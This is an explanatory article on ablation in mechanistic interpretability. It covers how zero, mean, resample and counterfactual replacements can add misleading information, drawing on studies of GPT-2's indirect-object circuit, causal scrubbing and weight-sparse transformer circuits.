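# When ablation adds information instead of removing it

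## What is ablation, and how can it add information?

Ablation is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network does. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the output of one part with some other value, lets the rest of the computation continue as usual, and compares the result with an untouched run. The part probably matters for the task if the answer gets much worse, and probably doesn't if nothing changes. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies which internal computations produce a model's behaviour, relies heavily on experiments of this kind. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) describe much of the field as resting on the single operation of changing an internal representation and observing the output.

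Ablating part of a neural network means replacing its output rather than removing it, because the parts downstream still need a vector of fixed length as input. The replacement can be zeros, an average, or the value from a different input. The rest of the network computes on these replacement values, so ablation may add information even when the researcher meant only to remove it.

### The residual stream

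An activation is the vector of numbers that a part of a network outputs on a given input, and a component is any part whose activation a researcher can replace: a neuron, a whole layer, a connection between two parts, even a single direction in the space of activations. Most of the relevant studies concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of component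 take a linear projection of the stream as input and add their output back in, so the stream at any layer is simply a sum:

stream after layer L = token embedding + Σ (attention head outputs up to L) + Σ (MLP outputs up to L)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token, and these scores determine the model's probabilities.

If a component outputs A(x) on input x and a researcher replaces that output with a, the stream changes by a − A(x), and every later component that projects from the affected directions receives a different input. Replacing the output with zeros also changes the stream, by −A(x). Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so the change does not fade by itself. In this sense, every replacement value passes information to the rest of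 the model, whether or not the researcher intended it to.

### Circuits, and a task to test them on

Because the stream is a sum, we can redraw the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges connect each component to every later one, with each edge carrying a separate input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, draw this graph for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards but still commonly used in research. The model has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, and the graph has 32,491 edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives, so it can test a much narrower claim.

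A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others (the "S-Inhibition Heads") turn attention away from the repeated name, and the "Name Mover Heads" copy the remaining name to the output. Because so many people have studied this circuit, researchers still use it as a test case, for example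 in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Many ablations on this task also need a corrupted version of the prompt. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence template and filled it with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no single answer is right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example in which the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" becomes "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

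The choice of corruption determines which components the experiment can detect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe several corruptions for IOI. If the corrupted prompt repeats the other name, the experiment finds components that track the answer's value and position. If it also swaps the order of the two names in the opening clause, the correct answer changes but its position doesn't, so the experiment finds components that track the answer's value but not those that track its position. Replacing all the names with new ones reveals every relevant component at once. None of these corruptions reveals components that track something common to both prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next.

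### Is it necessary, or is it sufficient?

Ablating one component on a clean prompt tests whether the behaviour needs that component, but redundancy complicates the answer. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the model's margin in favour of the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda liken this to an OR gate. If a component C fires when either A or B does, ablating only one of them does nothing, even though both are inputs to C. In an AND gate, where C needs both A and B, ablating either one breaks the behaviour. The reverse experiment, pasting clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt, finds both inputs of an OR gate but misses both inputs of an AND gate.

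Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own. This is the usual test of a proposed circuit, and the circuit's faithfulness is how closely it then reproduces the full model's output. Another option is to paste the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run, but Miller and colleagues note that clean signals can then travel through connections that aren't part of the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit confines the clean signal to it.

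The drawback is the number of replacements. Geng and colleagues tested a version of the IOI circuit with 963 edges, so the test overwrites the signals on nearly all of the model's other connections. The components inside the circuit still apply their usual functions, but to altered inputs. Geng and colleagues call this change in operating conditions context distortion.

Researchers usually score the outcome in one of two ways. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and the intact GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI. The share that survives an ablation is the logit difference recovered:

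logit difference recovered = 100 × (logit difference of the ablated model) ÷ (logit difference of the intact model)

The 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model, so it recovered 87%. That figure later turned out to depend heavily on the details of the ablation. A negative percentage means that the circuit scores the wrong name higher. A percentage above 100% means that it separates the names more strongly than the full model does, which also counts against it because it is supposed to copy the model.

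The other score, KL divergence, compares the whole output distribution. If p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and q(t) the ablated model's, then

KL divergence = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

with the sum over all tokens. It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows without limit as the ablated model's probability for a token that the intact model favours approaches zero.

Logit difference and KL divergence can each mislead when used alone. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in a corrupted run, where the wrong answer starts with the higher logit, an intervention that just breaks the model can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit. KL divergence detects a deviation in any direction, but it also counts variation unrelated to the task.

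### The replacement values

In the table below, A(x) is the component's activation on the current input x, X′ is an input drawn at random from a stated set, and E is an average over inputs. M(x) is the intact model's output, and M(x; c) is the model's output when the component is set to c.

| Ablation | What replaces A(x) | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | The component's average activation over a stated set of inputs |
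| Resample | A(X′) | Its activation on another input, the donor |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | Its activation on a donor π(x) that matches x except in the feature under study |
| Optimal | the c that minimises E[loss between M(X; c) and M(X)] | The single constant that keeps the ablated model closest to the intact one on average |
| Projection | A(x) − (v · A(x)) v | The same activation without its coordinate along the unit vector v |
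| Concept erasure | g(A(x)) | An edited activation from which a chosen class of predictors can no longer read a concept |

Projection ablation as written sets the activation's coordinate along v to zero, but a researcher can set it to the average instead. One form of concept erasure uses the edit g that changes the activation as little as possible while making it uncorrelated with the concept. An older technique adds random noise to the activation instead of replacing any of it.

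### Deletion and spoofing

To judge how important a component is, Li and Janson ask what is the best the model could have done on the task without it. They measure the damage from ablation as the average loss between the ablated model's output and the intact model's, and argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways.

Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the original activation held and later components needed. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement does by inserting information of its own. The inserted information may lead the model to treat the input as a different input. Or it may contradict what the untouched components carry, so that the model handles the input in a way it never handled any training input. Later activations can then become incoherent, because the model was never trained to behave sensibly in such a state.

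The IOI circuit illustrates the difference between removing information and adding it. The S-Inhibition Heads output, among other things, the position of the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads then avoid that position. If this signal were simply removed, nothing would favour one name over the other, and the model would probably split its probability between Mary and John. If a researcher instead replaced the signal with the S-Inhibition Heads' output from a prompt in which Mary's position holds the repeated name, the Name Mover Heads would avoid Mary and copy John, and the model would strongly favour the wrong answer. If the researcher replaced only half of the S-Inhibition Heads, some signals would mark John as the repeated name and others would mark Mary, and the effect on later layers would be hard to predict.

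Li and Janson show how large the gap can be with a toy example. A classifier has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on one component to distinguish them. When intact, it outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on x and (0, 1) on x′. Without the component's information, a rational classifier would output (0.5, 0.5), and the KL divergence from its intact output would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the activation from x′ during a run on x, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. The component held one bit of information in both cases, so the infinite divergence is a badly misleading measure of its importance. On real language tasks, Li and Janson find that spoofing accounts for most of the effect measured by the older methods.

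The distinction is easier to define than to measure. To observe deletion alone, a researcher would need a replacement value that later components treat as "no information", and a trained model may not have one. Li and Janson concede that this problem applies to their own method, since every value a component could take may convey something, if only weakly.

### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input, and partial if it can depend on that input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total, because neither a constant nor the activation from a randomly chosen donor contains information about the current input. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because the donor prompt shares most of its words with the original. Projection ablation is total for the coordinate along v, which becomes zero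 on every input, but partial for the activation as a whole.

Total ablation removes all information about the current input, but it can still add other information. A resampled activation, for example, carries a lot of information about the input it was taken from, and nothing in the vector shows that it came from a different input.

### Three faults that often go under one name

Researchers often call the trouble with ablation an "out-of-distribution" problem. That label conflates a false message, an off-distribution state and leftover information about the input, each of which can occur without the others.

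In the toy classifier, the activation from x′ carries false information, even though the model produces that activation all the time. The output depends on that component alone, so no other component provides conflicting information. The answer would be wrong, but a check for unusual activations would not detect the problem.

Off-distribution states are often harmless. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) counts an altered representation as divergent if it lies outside the set that natural inputs of the intended class produce. By a standard like that, almost any ablation of a single component produces a divergent representation. Li and Janson explain that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely, so changing one neuron alone produces a combination that practically never occurs. But if the later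 components respond to the new value as they did to the old one, no spoofing has occurred.

Distance from normal activations is therefore also a poor guide to whether a result is spurious. Liu and Chen tested this by planting artificial pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on the benchmark prompts, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen then tried to use distance from natural activations to tell which of the interventions that produced the expected answer had relied on a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance for every model, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These interventions aimed to switch an answer rather than simulate a component's absence, but it is hard to see why the same distances would do better with ablations.

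Leftover information hides a component's importance, whereas a false message tends to exaggerate it. Even a total ablation can leave information behind, because a feature that never varies across the task's prompts survives in the replacement. For example, a Name Mover Head's average activation over IOI-like prompts still signals that some name comes next. Miller and colleagues regard this as a choice of task rather than a mistake. In their view, researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name should use zero ablation, and those who take that decision as given should use mean ablation.

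Wang and colleagues averaged over the three-name prompts because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice, which is most of what the model needs to solve the task. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact. The replacement therefore depends on the current prompt's template, so their mean ablation is partial by the strict definition.

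Ablation sometimes leaves information in place by accident. Li and Janson averaged activations separately at each token position, and their IOI prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and ablating the component there would replace the activation with itself. They pooled the late positions to prevent this.

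## What does a component set to zero or to its average tell the rest of the network?

Zero and mean ablation both replace a component's activation with a constant, which holds no information about the current input. The constant can still trigger misleading responses in later components, because training shaped how they respond to particular values.

### Zero

Setting a transformer component's output to zero has the same effect as deleting the component, because components only add to the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use this equivalence to shrink models in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. But the later layers were trained with the component present, so Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation. They call zero an arbitrary value and suspect that later components rely on the average activation as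 an implicit bias term, a fixed offset present on every input. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice.

Suppose one coordinate of a head's output varies between 9 and 11, and a later neuron fires when the coordinate exceeds 10. Only the variation depends on the input. Replacing the coordinate with 10 removes the variation and nothing else. Replacing it with 0 also removes the constant 10 and gives the neuron a value far outside the training range.

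Some offsets are visible in the architecture. In the equations that Li and Janson give for a transformer, each attention head and each MLP block adds a bias vector that is the same on every input, and zeroing the output deletes that vector too. Position works in a similar way in GPT-2, where the stream at position j starts as

t(x_j) + p(j)

with t(x_j) a vector for the token and p(j) a vector for the position. Setting this sum to zero deletes the word, but also the model's record of where in the text it is, which is the same for every prompt. An average taken separately at each position would keep p(j). Not every model has this weakness. As Nanda explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the popular rotary method adds nothing to the stream and instead acts on the comparison between tokens inside each attention head.

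A component's output can matter to the rest of the network even when it is nearly constant. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to it. The product of query and key gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes a small circuit that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The key in this circuit detects quotation marks, and the query appears to be the same positive number for every input. Fixing the query at a constant across all the training text raised the model's loss by only 0.000026 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much. The query held almost no information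 about the input, but when it is zero, the quotation mark no longer scores higher than other tokens.

### The effect on everything else

Zeroing a component also changes how strongly later layers receive every other component. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each attention layer, each MLP block and the final conversion to logits. Nanda describes it as subtracting the vector's mean, dividing by its standard deviation, multiplying by learned weights and adding a learned offset. Only the division is non-linear, and it makes each component's strength depend on the size of all the others.

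Suppose a component contributes a vector of length 4, at right angles to a remainder of length 3, so the whole stream has length 5. Zeroing the component leaves a vector of length 3, which normalisation scales up to the usual size, so everything in the remainder reaches the next layer at 5/3 of its former strength. The logit of the right answer could rise by two thirds even though the ablated component had nothing to do with that answer.

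Mean ablation has the same side effect to a lesser degree. For any activation A,

average of ‖A‖² = ‖average of A‖² + variance of A

so the average of a varying vector is shorter than the vector typically is. The constant part of its length survives and the varying part does not.

García-Carrasco and colleagues' pruning experiments suggest that the lost offsets matter a good deal in practice. They worked backwards from the last layer of GPT-2 small, ablating one component at a time and permanently removing it if the KL divergence from the intact model rose by less than a threshold. The task was to supply the last letter of an acronym, as in "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer (". With zero ablation they could remove about 20% of the parameters, excluding the embedding matrices, before accuracy collapsed, whereas with mean ablation they removed 33% and the model still got every validation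 example right. The mean-ablated model kept all its MLP blocks but only two of its 144 attention heads, so on this task the other 142 could be replaced by constants, though apparently not by zeros.

A second comparison gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) searched GPT-2 small for a few connections whose ablation would reduce toxic text. They cut 12 of 11,611 connections with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation, with broadly similar effects. They note that zero can be a highly unusual value and so convey a "strong idiosyncratic signal" to the component that receives it. If zero ablation causes a larger disturbance per connection, that would explain why 12 were enough, although the two searches also weighted the toxic examples differently.

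Zero is less arbitrary in a model designed to give it meaning. Gao and colleagues used a form of normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, so that zero would have a privileged meaning in the residual stream. They also force about three quarters of the activations at each location to be exactly zero. In such a network, zero is an ordinary value for most components, and a small non-zero average may be more unusual.

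### The average

Mean ablation keeps the offset, which solves the problem of the coordinate that varied between 9 and 11. But the average may be a value the component never takes. For example, a component might represent the time on a clock face as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). If all times are equally common, the average is the centre of the circle, at distance 1 from every real activation. A later component that only takes a weighted sum of the two coordinates still gets a reasonable middle value, but one that relies on the point lying on the circle gets an input that doesn't correspond to any time.

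In the simplest case, a component a is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the model outputs a², which is 1 whichever value a takes. The average of a is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same here. Both change the output to 0, giving a squared error of 1 on every input, and a researcher would conclude that the component matters. Resample ablation replaces a with its value from another input, which is also +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1 and the error is zero. Setting a to +1 on every input also gives no error.

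Li and Janson state the conditions under which the mean is the right constant. If the output is a linear function of the activation, with coefficients M(X) that are independent of A(X), then replacing the activation with a constant c gives the average squared error

E‖M(X)(c − A(X))‖²

which is smallest when c is the average of A(X). Once the later computation f curves, this no longer holds. For a single number A with mean μ, expanding f to second order gives

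average of f(A) − f(μ) ≈ ½ f″(μ) × variance of A

For f(a) = a² the second derivative is 2 and the variance is 1, so the formula gives a gap of exactly 1. The gap comes entirely from the curvature of f and the spread of A. It would exist even if nothing downstream required information about A's value.

### An average over which inputs?

Mean ablation removes different things depending on which inputs the researcher averages over, so the term specifies a procedure only when the researcher states those inputs. Wang and colleagues used their three-name prompts, and García-Carrasco and colleagues used prompts from the task. Li, Davies and Nadeau used the training set, and Gao and colleagues used the text they had trained their models on.

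Caples explains a choice of mean ablation for circuits made of learned features using the example of a feature for "this is Python". Every prompt in the coding task is Python, so averaging over those prompts preserves the feature and the circuit doesn't need to include it. Zero ablation would force it into the circuit. Suppose the feature is 1 on Python and 0 elsewhere, and Python makes up 2% of a general collection of text. The feature's average is 1 over the task but 0.02 over the collection, so mean ablation with the collection's average would give almost the same result as zero ablation.

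### Redwood Research's objections

The best-known criticism of setting a component to zero or to its mean comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) consider how to test the claim that a component does not matter for an explanation of the model. They prefer resample ablation and raise three objections to zeros and means.

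Their first objection is that replacing activations with constants takes the model off its normal distribution in an unprincipled way. They draw a two-dimensional cloud of activations, mark the mean and zero, and note that the mean may not lie among plausible activations. The ablated model may then perform worse or better than it should. They find zero slightly more reasonable in a model trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training so that the network learns to work without them. But they say it is rarely clear how even such a model handles the zeros internally.

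The second is that the effect on the score is unpredictable. They imagine a model that predicts a number and gives larger answers when one module is set to its average. Training never corrected this because the module never took that value during training. Suppose the ablation adds 2 to every prediction on inputs where the module is irrelevant. If the model was guessing 3 too high on those inputs, its error grows to 5 and the module looks useful, but if it was guessing 3 too low, the error shrinks to 1 and the module looks harmful.

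This objection is weaker when the researcher scores the ablated model against the intact model's outputs instead of the true answers, as Li and Janson do. The change is then 2 in both cases, so the ablation can't appear to improve anything, but it still makes an irrelevant module look important.

The third objection is that constants remove variation that the model may depend on. Chan and colleagues describe a model with three modules, trained with dropout. It normally computes its answer from M1 and M2, but when dropout sets M2 to zero, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's average is zero, setting M2 to zero or to its mean reproduces exactly the condition that activates this backup. Performance barely changes, so M2 appears to have been doing nothing. Resampling M2 gives it a normal-looking but wrong value, so the backup stays off and performance drops significantly.

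A constant can make an important module look irrelevant, as it does here, or an irrelevant value look important, as in the a² example, so a researcher can't correct for the problem by assuming that the error always goes in one direction. Chan and colleagues admit that their example is somewhat unrealistic, but similar fallbacks do exist. The IOI heads that took over from the Name Mover Heads did so under mean ablation.

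### The case for the mean

The main argument for mean ablation is that it removes a component's specific value while keeping the context that all the reference inputs share. Li, Davies and Nadeau argue that if a later component had no access to what an earlier one had computed on this input, the average would be the most general estimate of the missing value. Where the later computation is roughly linear, the average also does less damage than a random donor's activation, which can itself be misleading. If the output in the earlier example were a instead of a², mean ablation would give an average squared error of 1 and resampling would give 2.

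Gao and colleagues at OpenAI make the most detailed recent defence of setting components to their average. They train transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they search for the smallest circuit that still performs the task to a set standard. The search selects which nodes to keep and freezes every other node at its average over the training text. A node can be as small as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. The resulting circuits are about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

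Gao and colleagues answer each of Redwood's objections. They argue that leaving the normal distribution matters only if the circuit depends on nodes it supposedly doesn't need, and that even then, an implausible state should harm performance much more often than it helps. Unpredictable effects on the score should also make circuits look worse on average, so they are unlikely to make the method look better than it is. To guard against the loss of important variation, Gao and colleagues also ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network alone, which caused performance to collapse.

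They also compare mean ablation with swapping activations between paired prompts, a form of counterfactual ablation. In one task the model must decide whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations within the pair leaves the name intact, so a circuit can score well without the part that tracks it. Mean ablation uses the average over the training text, which removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part. In early experiments, swapping gave good scores more easily but produced less satisfying circuits.

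Gao and colleagues do not claim that mean ablation is enough. Their circuits fail the full causal scrubbing test, which requires that any unimportant node can take any value from its usual distribution. They describe using the mean as a strictly weaker requirement, and it was much easier to meet in early experiments. But it isn't logically weaker, because the component in the a² example passes the resampling test and fails the mean test.

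A bigger gap in the defence is that it only covers the average case. Most implausible states probably do hurt a circuit, but the pruning procedure tries many combinations of frozen nodes and keeps those with a low loss, so it will tend to find the exceptions. The reverse test doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the model depends on the circuit's nodes. Those nodes could still do something different once everything else is frozen.

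Gao and colleagues' best evidence comes from an experiment that needs no ablation. One circuit in their pruned model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model works the same way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. They tested the unpruned model on long lists, and it made that mistake. For this circuit at least, the pruned version seems to reflect part of how the unpruned model works.

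### The reply on weight-sparse circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, the weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits again looked interpretable. Drori then compared the circuits with what the intact model does and found four kinds of mismatch.

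The first check used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". About 30 nodes got more than 95% of the answers right. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes at a similar loss. The smaller circuit for the real task is somewhat reassuring, but it is hard to argue that the model contained a mechanism for the nonsense task before the search assembled one.

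A second mismatch involves an attention head that, in the intact model, attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit for choosing the pronoun contained none of that head's query or key nodes, so all of them were zero. Every token then gets the same score, and softmax spreads the head's attention evenly over the text. The circuit still works because the nodes that carry the head's output are active on names and nearly inactive on other words. Zeroing the queries and keys therefore left attention on but made it uniform, and the circuit uses that pattern. Freezing the keys at one average value for every position would also make attention uniform, since equal keys receive equal scores.

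Drori also found nodes whose role changed after pruning. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the intact model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

Finally, Drori tested the pruned circuits on new inputs. The task was a simplified version of IOI in which the pronoun must match the gender of the first name, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite gender to the second name. The intact model can't have been using that second rule, because it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning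 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. This was partly because the pruning data couldn't separate the two rules, but ablation also made the wrong rule available, and the search often settled on it.

Layer normalisation contributed too. Pruning shrank the stream before the final normalisation, which then magnified whatever remained, so a few nodes with small contributions to the right answer could produce a confident prediction. Drori tested this by forcing the pruned model to use the intact model's scaling factors, and the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. This change also improved behaviour on same-gender prompts in one of the two models tested, but worsened it in the other.

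These experiments weaken the argument that implausible states will rarely help, but they don't directly refute Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori used zero ablation. Drori chose it early on because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. In hindsight, Drori writes, mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added around 100 nodes to the circuit for choosing a pronoun. A commenter on Drori's post had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits in other experiments, so the size advantage of zero ablation may not be general. Another commenter, who had seen results similar to Drori's with a different method, attributed them to the search. Among many nodes, some have effects that cancel, and a search can choose which to ablate until the answer is right, whether it uses zeros or means. This commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which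 of the discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave running, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

Drori also scored circuits by whether they contained the nodes whose individual ablation hurt the task most. Every circuit examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere, in no pattern Drori could interpret, and this was true for both mean and zero ablation. Drori suspects that these nodes mainly keep other activations in their normal range, much as a constant bias would, and so doubts that the score measures faithfulness.

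## Can an activation taken from a real input still mislead?

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one the component produced on another input, called the donor, rather than with a constant. A researcher runs the model on the donor and saves the activation, then runs the model on the original input, overwrites the component's activation with the saved one and lets the later layers continue. Any single donor might be unusual, so the researcher repeats this with many random donors and averages the results. The component produced every resampled activation on a real input, whereas it may never output zero or its own average.

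Counterfactual ablation follows the same steps with a carefully chosen donor. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component removes whichever of these facts it carries. A donor run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so if patching in one of its activations moves the answer towards "Paris", that activation probably carries information about the landmark. A donor run on an Italian version of the prompt would instead show which components track the language.

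Papers use these names differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" to mean replacing an activation with one from a corrupted or counterfactual version of the prompt. This ablation is only partial, because the replacement still carries information that the two prompts share. Using a random input instead makes the ablation total, so it helps to check which kind a paper means.

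### What does it mean for a component not to matter?

The main argument for random donors comes from *Causal scrubbing*. When a researcher says a module doesn't matter for some behaviour, Chan and colleagues think the more useful claim is that the behaviour may depend on the general distribution of the module's values, but not on which value goes with which input. Resampling tests this directly, because it keeps the distribution and breaks the link to the input. The stronger claim that the model never uses the module's output at all would call for replacing the output with huge numbers, and almost any module would fail that test.

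This is a good argument about one component on its own. But resampling also breaks the link between that component's value and the values of all the others, and later layers may depend on that link even when they need no information from the component.

### A real value that contradicts the other components

Even without any such link, a resampled activation does more than remove information. It pushes the output towards the donor's answer, which is why resampling gave twice the error of the mean in the earlier example where the output was simply a. For any output that is linear in a single number A, the average squared error under resampling is proportional to

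average of (A(X′) − A(X))² = 2 × variance of A

where X is the current input and X′ the donor. One variance comes from losing the current value, and the other comes from the donor's value, which varies for reasons unrelated to the current input.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image classifier with 12 blocks. By the same reasoning, a resampled activation should disturb the network about √2 times as much as the mean does, because the variance doubles. On 50,000 images, resampling did significantly more damage than the original ablation in seven blocks and significantly less in none. The two methods ranked the blocks almost identically (rank correlation 0.96), so the extra error need not change which components look important, at least when a researcher ablates one large block at a time.

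Correlations between components cause a bigger problem. Suppose components a and b are either both +1 or both −1, with equal chance, and the model outputs a × b. The output is then 1 on every input.

| Replacement | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| a from a random donor | +1 or −1, equally often | 2 |
| a set to its mean, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a and b from two separate donors | +1 or −1, equally often | 2 |
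| a and b from the same donor | 1 | 0 |

When a comes from a donor, it matches b half the time and the error is zero. The other half of the time, the output is −1 instead of +1, a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 2. Both +1 and −1 are normal values for a, but the model never produces a = +1 together with b = −1.

The output is always 1, so a carries no information about it, and a model without a could produce the same output. In Li and Janson's terms, the deletion part of the effect is zero and the whole error of 2 is spoofing. Setting a to a constant c gives an average error of c² + 1, so even the best constant, the mean of 0, only halves the error.

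Resampling correctly detects that a affects the output, since the model multiplies by it. But Chan and colleagues wanted to know whether the component's value carries information that the task needs, and resampling wrongly indicates that it does.

### Why do combinations of real states go wrong?

The problem in the a-times-b example is quite general. Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping coordinates between real states will eventually produce a state outside the natural set, for nearly any shape that set might have.

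Their simplest case is a disc of radius r. Suppose the model's states for one class of inputs fill this disc, and write each state as two coordinates measured from the centre. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, the result is (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 41% further out than any natural state. More generally, combining the first coordinate u₁ of one state with the second coordinate v₂ of another leaves the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r².

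The appendix extends this to any number of dimensions. A set of states is patch-closed if swapping any selection of coordinates between any two members always gives a state in the set. Grant and colleagues prove that a set is patch-closed exactly when it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately.

Patching can build any such combination of values, t₁ to t_d, because for each coordinate i, some real state has the value tᵢ. We can start with a state whose first coordinate is t₁, paste in t₂ from a second state, then t₃ from a third, and so on. If the set is patch-closed, every step stays inside it, so the finished combination belongs to it too. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes is patch-closed, which rules out balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes.

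The only natural states in the a-times-b example are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), so resampling a and b separately can produce (+1, −1) or (−1, +1), which are not natural. The proof also works when each coordinate is a component's whole activation, so resampling components separately is guaranteed to produce only natural combinations if every component can take any of its values regardless of the others. That independence seems unlikely in a transformer, where components respond to the same text and read from the same residual stream.

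The theorem doesn't say that the unnatural states do any harm. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing a large positive value with a small positive one changes nothing, even if that small value never occurs alongside the rest of the state. But Grant and colleagues also construct a case where the harm looks like a successful experiment. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

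and the model's decision depends on the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. The original state is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and the donor's is (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. Pasting only the donor's h₂ into the original gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1.

This is the donor's answer, so a researcher would probably conclude that h₂ carries the information behind the decision. Pasting in h₁ and h₂ together would have left y at 1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise when a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

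### One donor or several?

Taking a and b from the same donor removes the error completely, but whether researchers should use one donor for everything depends on the claim they want to test.

The question comes up in causal scrubbing, the testing procedure that Chan and colleagues built on resampling. A hypothesis specifies which components matter and what feature each one represents, such as whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The algorithm works backwards from the output and replaces each component's activation with one from a donor input. If the component matters, the donor is chosen at random from inputs with the same value for that feature, so an input starting with 5 could receive the activation from an input starting with 8. If the component doesn't matter, the donor can be any input. If the hypothesis is right, making all these swaps at once should leave the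 model's average loss unchanged.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* considers four activations that supposedly don't matter, two feeding into one important component and two into another. A researcher could take all four from one donor, use one donor for each pair, or use four donors. Chan and colleagues consider all three options reasonable, though each tests a slightly different hypothesis. Using more donors allows more swaps, so it tests a more specific claim. By default, they use one donor for each important component, shared by all of its unimportant inputs.

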